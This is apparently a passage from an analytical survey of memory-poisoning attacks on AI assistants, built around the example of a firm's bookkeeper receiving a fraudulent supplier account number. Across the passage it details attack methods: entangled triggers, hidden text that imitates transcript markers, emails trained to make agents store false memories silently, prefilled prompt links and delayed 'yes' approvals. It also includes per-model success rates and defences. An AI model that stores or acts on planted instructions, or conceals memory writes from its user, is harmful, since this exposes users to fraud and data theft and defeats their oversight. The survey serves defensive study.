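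*MemPoison* describes an attack designed to survive rewriting by the memory manager. The attack plants a false entry that is meant to stay dormant until a later request contains a particular phrase, the *trigger*. A memory manager can disable such an entry by dropping the trigger as irrelevant, saving it separately from the false claim, or rewording it. To prevent this, the attack puts the trigger and the claim in one sentence where each depends on the other. It also makes the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, since rewriting models tend to copy names exactly. A computer search also adjusts the trigger so that requests containing it closely match the false entry and ordinary requests don't.

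With one poisoned entry among 2,000 benign ones in Mem0, three agents saved the poisoned entry in 94% to 98% of attempts, and 91% to 95% of later requests containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer. Retrieval changed little when the store held 7,000 benign entries. Benign entries offer little protection because the trigger, not the subject of the request, determines what the memory system retrieves.

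The need for a trigger is also the attack's main weakness, because the bookkeeper's ordinary request for the month's payments wouldn't contain the trigger. The attacker has to choose a phrase that the bookkeeper is likely to use, or reach the assistant a second time by getting the phrase into something it reads during the later session.

The researchers also tried the attack on HERMES through its normal chat interface, with a harmful medical recommendation presented as the user's own preference. Four models appear both in this test and in an earlier one where a separate memory system did the writing:

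| Model | Separate memory system, write rate | Separate memory system, later success | HERMES, write rate | HERMES, later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 97% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 20% | 12% |

In HERMES, where the model itself decides what to save, Claude Opus 4.6 seldom saved the recommendation, but it usually followed a false entry that another program had already stored. The researchers credit the model's safety training. That training may help less with a false account number, which, unlike harmful medical advice, can't be recognised from its content.

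### Group channels

In a group channel, the attacker and the victim use the same assistant. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe an attack they call cross-user poisoning, in which one participant posts ordinary-looking messages that enter the group's shared state and later change what the assistant does. They attribute the problem to today's language models having no mechanism for keeping different users' interactions separate.

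Products already work this way. *MemPoison* gives the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds up context for the channel as a whole.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried a similar arrangement with real people in *Agents of Chaos*. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents on Discord and by email, and many of them tried to make the agents fail. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it, and a conversation could lead it to edit its own memory files and operating instructions. The case studies include agents obeying people who weren't their owners and someone spoofing an owner's identity.

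In another case, a non-owner got an agent to keep a link to an editable document in its memory. Anyone who can edit the document can change what the agent reads later without changing the memory entry, so an auditor who checks only the entry would miss the change. The study was exploratory and doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that they can work outside a scripted benchmark.

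In a group channel, unlike a shared store of private chats, other people can see the false claim. If the contractor posts a new account number for the timber supplier, the joiner may spot it and object. The software can also identify which account posted the message. That helps only if the memory entry keeps the contractor's name, because the contractor may well have useful news about the supplier but has no authority to change where the firm sends its money.

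### When the owner is wrong

In the remaining case, the joiner passes on a wrong account number in good faith, either because they misheard a digit on the phone or because the caller was a fraudster.

Arguably, only the deliberate attack should be called poisoning. An attacker chooses a falsehood that benefits them, words it so that the assistant will retrieve it at the right moment, and tries something else if a defence blocks it. The anchor in *InjecMEM* and the trigger in *MemPoison* exist only because someone designed them. Honest mistakes don't adapt to defences, and suspending the joiner's account would be a poor response to a misheard digit.

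Honest users can also poison an agent's memory. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o agents that shared one memory among several users, all of them honest. In their example, one user tells a hospital agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and later gives a wrong count to a colleague who means the calendar year. The researchers wrote similar conventions, each reasonable for the person who stated it, and paired them with later tasks that the agent could otherwise do correctly. The stored conventions changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset.

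The researchers chose conventions that were likely to cause errors, so these figures don't show how often this happens in normal use. The statements were also true for the people who made them, unlike the joiner's account number. Even so, the experiment shows that ordinary remarks can spread through memory about as effectively as some attacks. One remedy they tried was to rewrite each interaction before storage to remove local conventions. This cut the rate on a Slack dataset from 57% to 6% and didn't require judging anyone's intentions.

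A definition based on intent is also hard to apply to the deceived joiner, who means no harm but is carrying out the fraudster's plan. Whether the entry counted as poisoned would depend on a phone call the assistant never heard. It makes more sense to call the entry poisoned in both versions and reserve "attack" for cases where someone intended the harm.

The assistant is unlikely to be able to tell the two versions apart, because the sentence is the same, the account is genuine and the joiner has the authority to update supplier details. Fei and colleagues proved a very similar limit for forged notices. The owner may also submit someone else's words, by pasting them or opening a link that fills in the message box, and these look to the assistant like the owner's own.

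It is more realistic to detect that the claim is false, whatever the motive. The model's general knowledge sometimes helps. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that, in tests of 20 models, false facts that contradicted the model's training were corrected without intervention, but planted preferences and personas were not. If the joiner says that oak is a metal, the assistant will probably not rely on it for long, but it has no general knowledge with which to check the supplier's bank details.

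The assistant could compare the new account number with the one already in memory, or ask the joiner to call the supplier on a number the firm has used before. It could also store the claim as a report: "On 3 March the joiner said, after a phone call, that the supplier had changed banks; not confirmed." That entry is true even if the caller was a fraudster, and it gives the bookkeeper a reason to check before paying.

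## Poisoning through documents, emails and webpages

An attacker who poisons memory through a document, email or webpage controls only that content, and has no access to the account, the memory store or the later session. The attacker also can't see whether the assistant stored the false entry, so they can't learn from a failed attempt.

An attacker in this position has less power than someone at the keyboard, but far more people can attack this way, because anyone who knows the firm's email address can send it a message. The fraudster can also install a similar assistant on their own computer and test drafts on it until one works. Most of the automated attacks that researchers have built depend on this kind of testing.

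### Demonstrations on real products

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a full attack of this kind on ChatGPT's Mac app, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted webpage or document, which contained instructions that led ChatGPT to save a memory. That memory made ChatGPT add an image, which could be invisible, to its replies. The app fetched the image from the attacker's server, using a web address that included the user's messages. Because ChatGPT carried its saved memories into every new chat, one visit to the page exposed all the user's later conversations.

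The attack combined two weaknesses, and OpenAI treated them differently. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June Rehberger showed that a planted memory could steal data. OpenAI released a fix in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the app, but it only stopped the images from sending data out, so a website or document could still write to memory. The fix would not have helped the joinery firm, because a false account number does harm even if no data reaches the fraudster.

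By September 2025 OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used a connected app such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail, according to *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware. When a user shared a file that Radware's researchers had prepared, ChatGPT stored two rules in its memory. One rule made ChatGPT open an email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it before answering any message. The other made it save any sensitive information the user shared. The attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending a new email, without changing the memory entry. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

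Summaries can carry the attack too. For Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a travel assistant on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI applications. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise it, and the summary becomes part of the assistant's instructions in later sessions. The attack then runs as follows:

1. An attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link, and the assistant fetches the page, which contains hidden text.
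2. The session ends, and the summarising model receives a transcript that includes the page. Part of the hidden text imitates the markers around the transcript, so the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own and copies them into the summary.
3. Days later the user books another trip. The assistant makes the booking and silently sends the details to the attacker's server.

Nothing odd appears in the first chat because the attacker wrote the hidden text for the summariser, not for the model that talks to the user. Unit 42 ran the test with Bedrock's Guardrails, an optional filter, switched off. Amazon responded that Guardrails gives effective protection when it has a policy against prompt attacks, and the researchers agree that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this particular attack.

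Researchers staged all of these attacks, and the success rates reported elsewhere for this route come from laboratory tests. None of these reports describes a criminal using the technique. That is only weak evidence that criminals don't use it, since a firm that paid the wrong account might never connect the loss with an email its assistant had read weeks earlier. Pulipaka and colleagues do cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on companies trying to profit by planting recommendations in assistants' memories.

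### How often a document gets a false entry stored

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning works. In this attack, a false entry stays unused in the assistant's memory until a later conversation makes it relevant.

Each of the 700 test cases paired a document with a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court rulings, company filings, code and emails. In 500 cases the false memory concerned what the assistant says. Examples include a brand the user supposedly prefers, a political belief and an invented debt. In the other 200 it concerned what the assistant does with its tools. One such false memory was that the user wants a clause about protective equipment left out of job offer letters. In every case the user asked an ordinary question about the document. A memory write counted as successful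 only if a judge model found that the stored entry kept the attacker's meaning.

The researchers used an automated search to find a single template meant to work with any document and any false memory. One model proposed wordings, a smaller model served as the target, and a critic explained why attempts failed. After about 200 rounds they had 30 candidates, and they chose one by testing them on two Claude models that were not among the six used in the final tests. The search used only behaviour goals, which may be one reason the template worked less well for actions.

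These are the write rates with no added defence. In the "tool" columns, the model that talks to the user also writes to memory, and in the "manager" columns, a separate memory manager writes to it.

| Model | Behaviour, tool | Behaviour, manager | Action, tool | Action, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
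| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

An older attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, produces a very different ranking of the models. With a memory tool and behaviour goals, its write rate was below 5% on both GPT models and 0% on Claude, but between 62% and 79% on the other three. Tested only with this attack, the GPT models would have looked safe. Resistance to a known attack is weak evidence of resistance to one tuned by trial and error.

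Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to poison in every column, but part of its resistance depended on the content of the memory. When the researchers asked it directly, as the user, to save the action goals, it still refused 43.5% of them. Unlike a new account number for a supplier, many of those goals were plainly harmful, such as sending private data to a stranger.

The write rate depended heavily on how explicit the request was. In a smaller test with 20 versions of the wording, it was 97.5% on GPT-5.4 for direct requests to save something and 8.3% for soft, indirect phrasing. By contrast, HERMES often stored plain false facts in the tests by Dash and colleagues. Among many other differences between the tests, HERMES has a standing policy of saving useful facts, and the false facts in its tests were part of the material it was working on, whereas the false memory in the sleeper tests usually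 had nothing to do with the document.

### Why the surrounding software matters

The separate manager lowered the write rate for every model because it received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document. To reach memory, the false claim had to appear in the answer, and the manager then had to select it for storage.

That barrier is weaker against the supplier's email than the table suggests, because a good summary of the post gives the manager the new bank details. The barrier also depends on how the developer connects the parts. In the Bedrock demonstration, the summariser received the webpage itself.

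The write rate also depended heavily on the manager. When the researchers gave the same conversations to five small models acting as managers, the write rate across all six assistants ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a more selective manager would probably have produced lower figures in the table.

Even with a memory tool, the rates depend partly on the software around the model. Providers differ in their instructions about memory and in how they present an uploaded document. Claude receives a document inside labelled tags, while GPT models receive it as unwrapped plain text. Anthropic's instructions warn the model that stored memories may be malicious. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with a Claude-style or Gemini-style set-up, its write rate fell from near the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted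 action goals fairly well in the more permissive set-ups, which suggests training accounts for some of its caution. The swap changed the instructions, the memory tool and the document format all at once, so it doesn't show which of them protects the model.

Companies don't publish all of these details, and the researchers had to rebuild some of the instructions from leaked copies. To check the result, they took 25 cases per product that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the live websites. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 cases, Claude in 24, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes replied that it had saved a memory when none was visible. The 24 out of 25 on Claude means that the laboratory copy behaves much like the real product, not that the attack nearly always succeeds there, because the researchers had picked cases that already worked. Adding warnings to the model's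 instructions cut the rate at which false memories were stored to almost nothing on some models but reduced it much less on others.

### What the stored entry did later

To study later sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories in the store themselves so they could test every model on the same number of cases. Half of the later requests were on a subject related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to give the assistant.

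They also ran the whole chain from document to later behaviour on five of the six models, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last column gives those results, which come from entries the models wrote during the attack, so each figure isn't the product of the others in its row.

| Type of false memory | Later request | Retrieval rate | Use rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41–73.9% |
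| Behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1% |
| Action | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
| Action | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5% |

How closely the later request related to the false entry made more difference than the choice of model. The bookkeeper's request for the month's payments is closely related to a false account number, so the rows for related requests apply. A request to write to a customer about a staircase would rarely bring up the false entry.

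For related actions, four models had end-to-end rates between 60% and 66%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3%. Its rate was low only because it wrote just three false memories to its store in the 100 related cases. It acted on all three. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar result in *MemPoison*. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern for behaviour goals, with a write rate of 94% and a use rate of 45.6%.

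The retrieval method can weaken the protection for unrelated requests. When the researchers replaced the selecting model with a search that always returned the five most similar memories, the search returned false entries about actions for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests. The model ignored most of these entries, but the researchers estimate an end-to-end rate of up to 27.5% for unrelated requests when the search returned more memories.

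They attribute the pattern to the model's failure to distinguish useful context from planted context. A false memory about the subject at hand looks like the user preferences and working rules the model should follow, so the model can act on it while still doing what the user asked. At the joinery firm, the assistant would draft the payment correctly except for the account number.

### Email, and whether the user notices

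The sleeper tests didn't require the assistant to hide the memory write, and some models told the user about it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request, and it openly refused in 41.9% of such cases for behaviour goals. It also tended to tell the user when it did save the entry. GPT-5.5 openly refused in only 0.4% of the cases where it stored nothing, and usually answered the question without comment. A bookkeeper who sees an unexpected message about a saved memory can delete the entry, so an attacker would prefer the assistant to store it silently.

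In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attack an agent with a single email. They count the attack as successful only if the email puts a false entry into the agent's memory, leaves no sign of this in the agent's reply, and changes the agent's behaviour in a later session.

They built a benchmark, WhisperBench, around a working mail server. Each of its 108 cases has an inbox with ordinary emails and one from the attacker, a false memory for the attacker to plant, and an ordinary request for a later session. The false memories threaten health, money, the accuracy of information, computer security or the running of daily business. The agent comes across the attacker's email in one of two ways. In foreground use, the user asks it to go through the inbox. In background use, a timer starts the agent while the user is away, and it may send no message unless something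 looks urgent.

The attack program, MEMGHOST, is a language model that the researchers trained to write these emails. They trained it on a local imitation of a personal agent, giving it a high score when the agent stored the false memory where it would persist and did not reveal this in its reply. After training, the model could write an email for a new false memory in one attempt, without first contacting the victim. The researchers used 52 of the cases for training and the other 56 for testing.

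The "all three" columns show the share of emails that met all three conditions, a stricter measure than an end-to-end rate that ignores whether the user could notice.

| Model | Background, write rate | Background, all three | Foreground, write rate | Foreground, no sign in the reply | Foreground, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
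| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

Five kinds of hand-written command, each with a request for silence, never got GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write to memory. The attack therefore needed the training to succeed, and a fraudster who simply typed an order into an email would have failed against both models.

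The high rates are also partly due to how the cases were chosen. The researchers began with 200 candidates, planted each false memory directly in OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. WhisperBench therefore tests whether an email can deliver false memories that are already known to change at least that agent's behaviour once stored.

MiniMax-M2.5 stored almost every false memory in foreground use, but its replies usually revealed this because the model tends to include its reasoning in them. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers train agents to work quietly and report only the result, which makes a hidden write harder for the user to spot.

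In a further foreground test, the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, which exposed many of the hidden memory writes. The share of emails that met all three conditions fell from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and remove the entry. When the agent runs in the background, no user is present to ask for a report.

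The emails also worked on agents that were not used to develop MEMGHOST. HERMES running GPT-5.4 met all three conditions in 82.1% of background cases and 51.8% of foreground cases. When Mem0 replaced OpenClaw's note files, the rate was 85.7% in background cases. OpenClaw's selective saving policy had reduced its write rates in the tests by Dash and colleagues, but it gave little protection against these emails.

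### Invented records of past success

*MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that plants records of tasks that supposedly went well, rather than a fact or preference as in the email attack. Like MINJA, this attack relies on the agent copying its approach from records of similar tasks, but here the attacker puts the records in a file such as a README, the introductory document that comes with a software project.

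The file looks like ordinary documentation but contains invented examples of success along with executable code. When the agent processes the file, it builds a lasting store of these examples. When the user later gives it an ordinary task, the agent searches the store by both wording and meaning, finds an invented example that resembles the task, and follows its unsafe procedure. The attack needs no special trigger phrase, and it lasts until someone clears the memory.

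At the joinery firm, the file might describe a dozen supplier payments that went through smoothly without a call to confirm new bank details. The agent infers that it can skip the call because the examples appear to have worked, even though no single line tells it to. The false precedents that Dash and colleagues tested follow a similar idea. *MemoryGraft*'s method requires the agent to process a file containing code and build a memory store from it, which is more than an email attack requires. Coding agents do this routinely, but an assistant that only reads the firm's post might not.

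### Optimising for the whole chain

A change that helps the attack at one step can hurt it at another. Suppose the fraudster fills an email with phrases about monthly payments so that the assistant will retrieve the entry when the bookkeeper asks for them. The extra text may crowd out the account number when the assistant condenses the email into a note. Or the note may keep the account number but drop the phrases meant to make it easy to find.

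*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The researchers tested four earlier attacks, including the sleeper attack, in 100 cases on four memory systems. Changing the attack text to improve retrieval lowered the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. In a separate comparison, the retrieval rate was 93.1% when the researchers put the attack text directly into the memory store and 77.9% when the memory system processed it first. Studies that plant entries by hand can therefore overstate how often a real attack's entries are retrieved.

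Their own attack, PipePoison, tests the whole chain on local copies of memory systems. These copies already hold genuine memories on the same subject, so the false entry has to compete with them. After each run, the program checks whether the false claim was stored, was retrieved for a related request and changed the answer. It then revises the text, focusing mostly on the step that is limiting the attack. An attacker who knows which software the victim uses can test on that alone. Otherwise, the program tests on several different systems at once and looks for a text that works across them.

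The researchers tested PipePoison on 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system. They report AUR, which here means the share of attempts that get through all three steps. Pulipaka and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the use rate alone, so readers can't compare the two directly. PipePoison's AUR was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack when the rehearsal matched the victim's software, and 16 points higher on systems it had never rehearsed on. With eight different defences in place, its AUR was still between 41% and 66%.

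The researchers made the comparison with earlier attacks that they had adapted to their own tests, and the agents and memory systems were all open-source. Attackers can freely install open-source software and practise on it, but they can't do this with the memory system inside a commercial product such as ChatGPT. Zang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar systems suggest that this would hinder attackers less than one might hope.

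## When the user delivers someone else's words

In some attacks, an outsider writes the text, but the user delivers it to the assistant by clicking a link, pasting a message or replying "yes". These attacks don't clearly belong to either route. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of attacks on web-browsing agents, distinguishes user-side attacks, where the harmful goal enters through the user's prompt, from web-side attacks, where it originates from a website. An attack that uses a website button to fill in the user's prompt fits both definitions.

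### Prefilled links

Many assistants accept links that contain a prompt in the web address. The feature has ordinary uses, such as sending a question from the browser's search bar.

Suppose the joiner is reading an article about drying oak on a timber merchant's website and clicks a button marked "Summarize with AI".

1. The button opens the joiner's usual assistant, where the joiner is already logged in.
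2. A prompt appears in the message box. It asks for a summary of the article, and then asks the assistant to remember the merchant as a trusted source on timber.
3. Depending on the assistant, the prompt runs immediately or waits for the joiner to press Enter.
4. The model receives the whole prompt as the joiner's message. It writes the summary and may also save the merchant as a trusted source.
5. Weeks later the joiner asks where to buy oak, and the entry tilts the answer towards this merchant.

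The joiner gets a real summary, so nothing prompts them to look at the rest of the request.

### What Microsoft counted

In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of these links, calling the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found at least 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples instruct the assistant to remember a site as a trusted or authoritative source, and the most aggressive include whole passages of advertising copy.

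The study shows only attempts to store memories. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved anything, or whether anyone later received a biased recommendation. Microsoft does say that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

The only stored memory entry in the study comes from a demonstration with an invented website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots. In them, the link opens Perplexity, and a memory entry dated 29 January 2026 then records the website's request as the user's own preference, listing the site as their preferred source of productivity advice.

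The figure of 50 also doesn't measure how common the buttons are, because a review of email misses links that people click on websites, and a single prompt can appear in any number of emails. The study is still good evidence that people other than researchers try to plant memories, which the staged attacks on ChatGPT and Bedrock couldn't show. Microsoft also published queries that companies can use to search their own email for such links.

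An entry of this kind can help people other than the company that planted it. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust its comments and forum posts. If the merchant's site has a comment section, a fraudster could post there and benefit from the trust created by the merchant's button.

### The case for the buttons

Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, including a free code package called CiteMET. Yesilyurt (2025), the marketer behind the method, calls it "SEO for AI memory" in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the practice of adapting webpages to rank higher in search results.

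Yesilyurt compares the buttons to the ones that share an article on LinkedIn or WhatsApp. The comparison works for many of the suggested uses, where the prompt doesn't mention memory. A recipe site's button might ask for ingredient substitutions, for example, and a news site's for the implications of a story. The comparison works less well when the prompt also asks the assistant to remember the site. Someone who shares an article on WhatsApp chooses who receives it and knows what they are sending, but someone who clicks "Summarize" can't tell from the label that the prompt also asks for a lasting preference.

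Yesilyurt responds to the charge of gaming the system by saying that every indexed website already feeds language models, and that the buttons only let a company control how its content is introduced. But an indexed page reaches the model as web content, while the button's text arrives in the user's message, where the model is more likely to treat it as an instruction to follow.

Yesilyurt is also open about wanting to influence later sessions, and suggests that shops get customers to click before Black Friday so that their assistants already remember the brand when asked what to buy. The evidence that this works is thin. Yesilyurt shows screenshots of traffic from AI assistants but no comparison with similar pages that lacked the buttons, and expects relatively few readers to click. Labelling the button "Summarize this and remember us" would answer the charge of deception, but probably even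 fewer people would click it.

### What assistant makers have changed

Microsoft says the prompts run automatically after a click. According to Tenable's security advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, this was once true of ChatGPT. BeyondMachines reports that OpenAI has since added protections that use a label the browser attaches to each request, showing whether it came from another site. In *It's Dead Jim?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that prompt links now fill in the message box without sending the prompt.

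Microsoft's Copilot assistant had changed before the study appeared. Jeloudev (2025) complained in *Copilot Web App* in November 2025 that links no longer filled the chat box and that starting a conversation took an extra click.

Researchers kept finding ways around the extra step. According to Windows Central (2026), Microsoft patched a flaw in January 2026 that had let a Copilot link run its prompt as soon as the page loaded. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another flaw, in which an undocumented addition to the link made Copilot Personal run the prompt at once. The researchers learned of the addition by repeatedly asking Copilot why automatic prompts were impossible. Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported the problem. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

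Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for computers, had a similar flaw. Luz (2026) reports in *PromptFiction* that one click on a link could make the app act on a prompt the user had not sent. Since Anthropic's fix, the user can read the prompt first and must send it before the app acts on it.

Waiting for Enter protects users only if they can see what they are sending. Luz had also found that a link to the Claude website could contain text that was invisible in the message box but reached the model when the user pressed Enter (*Claudy Day*, 2026). Anthropic fixed this too. Even visible text is easy to miss in a long prompt, and a link to Claude Desktop can carry about 14,000 characters, according to Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link*.

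The same help page shows that an app can track whether something came from a link. If the link names a folder on the user's computer, Claude Desktop treats the folder as untrusted and asks for confirmation, even if the user has trusted that folder before. The page doesn't describe similar treatment for the prompt, which the user reviews and sends. Microsoft lists "content separation" among Copilot's protections, which distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content, but it doesn't say which category a prefilled prompt falls into.

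### Pasted and copied text

Microsoft lists pasting as a separate way to poison memory, in which someone tricks a user into pasting a prompt that contains a memory command. A user can also paste such a command without being tricked. The bookkeeper, for example, might paste the fraudster's email into the chat and ask for help with a reply. If the assistant had opened the email itself, the software could have labelled it as outside content, but pasting puts the email in the same message as the bookkeeper's question.

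This undermines one of the warnings that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote to protect assistants from hostile documents. They tell the model to save a memory only if the user's own typed query asks for it, independently of any uploaded material, and warn that a document may end with a request phrased as if the user had typed it. The model can look for the point where an uploaded file ends and the user's question starts, but a pasted email may have no such boundary. A prefilled prompt puts the request to remember in the user's query, which is where they tell the model to look for a genuine one.

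Software can often detect pasted text, but people also paste their own notes and type information they got from others. *ASPI* (2026), a study of agents that ask users clarifying questions, describes a "human relay", in which the user looks up the answer in material that an attacker controls. For example, if the assistant asks which account to pay, a bookkeeper might type in the number from a fraudster's email, and paste detection would miss it.

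### A "yes" to something else

An outsider's text can also lead the user to approve a memory write unknowingly. Rehberger demonstrated this on Google's Gemini in February 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools while processing untrusted material, and this protection seemed to cover its memory tool, but the attack got around it by delaying the tool call.

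The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain details about the user if the user's next message was "yes", "sure" or "no". Gemini then offered to say more about Einstein. When the user said "yes", Gemini saved several false details, including that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. When later asked the user's age, Gemini relied on the false entry.

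The user contributed only one word, in answer to a different question. "No" was also on the list, so the reply didn't have to express agreement. The memory write looked authorised because the last event before it was a message from the user. In an earlier post, Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, Rehberger had called this kind of problem a "confused deputy", a program that has authority and uses it for someone who has none.

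Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, with some justification. The condition appeared in the summary, where a careful reader could notice it, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link whenever it saved a memory. The user also had to open a hostile document and keep talking. If that happens, though, the approach may work well. In tests by Dash and colleagues, both agents stored commands that depended on a "yes" more often than commands that called for an immediate write. Their example is also less whimsical than Rehberger's. A policy document instructs the agent to record, once the user says "yes", that the user is exempt from two-factor login checks for 90 days.

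A "yes" may be weak evidence of approval even when the question is relevant. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people deceived through AI agents, argues that someone who delegates a task starts asking "Is this done?" instead of "Is this safe?" Rehberger recommends explicit confirmation before an assistant saves a memory. For that to help the bookkeeper, the confirmation request would have to show the entry, including the new account number, so that "yes" could only refer to that entry.

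### A forged request to ChatGPT

The user may not need to send a message. In October 2025 the security company LayerX reported an attack on ChatGPT's memory that used cross-site request forgery, a long-established technique against websites. A victim who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page. The page makes the victim's browser send a request to ChatGPT, with the victim's login credentials automatically attached. ChatGPT accepts the request as the user's, and hidden instructions enter its memory.

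LayerX presented this as a vulnerability in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, but said it affected ChatGPT users in any browser. It considered Atlas users more exposed because they are logged in to ChatGPT by default and because Atlas stopped only 6 of the 103 malicious pages in LayerX's tests. Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%. These figures measure how often each browser blocked a malicious page, not how often a page that loaded could write to memory.

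The public evidence for this attack is weaker than for Rehberger's. LayerX withheld the technical details, and its worked example omits the forged request and shows only a later session in which ChatGPT adds code from a hostile server to a script. SC Media's coverage relies on LayerX's account, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding. LayerX says it reported the problem to OpenAI but doesn't mention a response or a fix.

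LayerX also does not say whether the request started a chat in which the model saved the memory or wrote to the store directly. If it wrote directly, training the model to reject suspicious requests would not have prevented the attack, because the model was not involved in saving the memory.

### Three ways to classify the same button

The timber merchant's button belongs to a different category depending on what the classification goes by.

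If we classify by channel, this case belongs to the conversation route, because the prompt arrives as the joiner's message. The channel is the easiest thing for software to identify, and it matches what the model receives. But classifying this way gives the merchant's request the same standing as the joiner's own words.

If we classify attacks by who wrote the text, the button belongs with hostile documents and webpages, because the merchant wrote the prompt. This classification captures the danger better, but it also casts doubt on text that the user has chosen to adopt. Suppose the bookkeeper pastes in payment rules from the firm's accountant and asks the assistant to remember them. The resulting memory is legitimate even though an outsider wrote the rules.

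If poisoning depends on who intended the memory write, a joiner who reads the prompt, likes the merchant and presses Enter has authorised the entry. By the same test, the entry is poisoned if the joiner only wanted a summary, even though the button, the prompt and the stored words are identical.

| Case | Channel | Who wrote the text | Who wanted the entry saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, and the joiner read the prompt | User's message | Merchant | Merchant and joiner |
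| Button, and the joiner wanted only a summary | User's message | Merchant | Merchant |
| Accountant's rules, pasted with a request to remember them | User's message | Accountant, apart from the request | Bookkeeper |
| Document that waits for a "yes" | Document, then user's reply | Attacker, apart from the "yes" | Attacker |
| Forged request | User's login, with no message from the user | Attacker | Attacker |
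| Joiner passes on a fraudster's account number | User's message | Joiner | Joiner and fraudster |

The user's intent is the best guide to whether an entry is authorised, but software can't observe it. An entry the user wanted can also still be false, as with the deceived joiner.

A system that trusts everything in the user's channel will therefore accept the merchant's request. The rule from Pulipaka and colleagues would probably allow it too, because the request to save is in the user's message and not in an uploaded document. *CommandSans* (2025), a defence against instructions hidden in tool results, largely does not address direct injection, on the grounds that users have no interest in harming their own system. The joiner has no such interest but still delivers the merchant's text.

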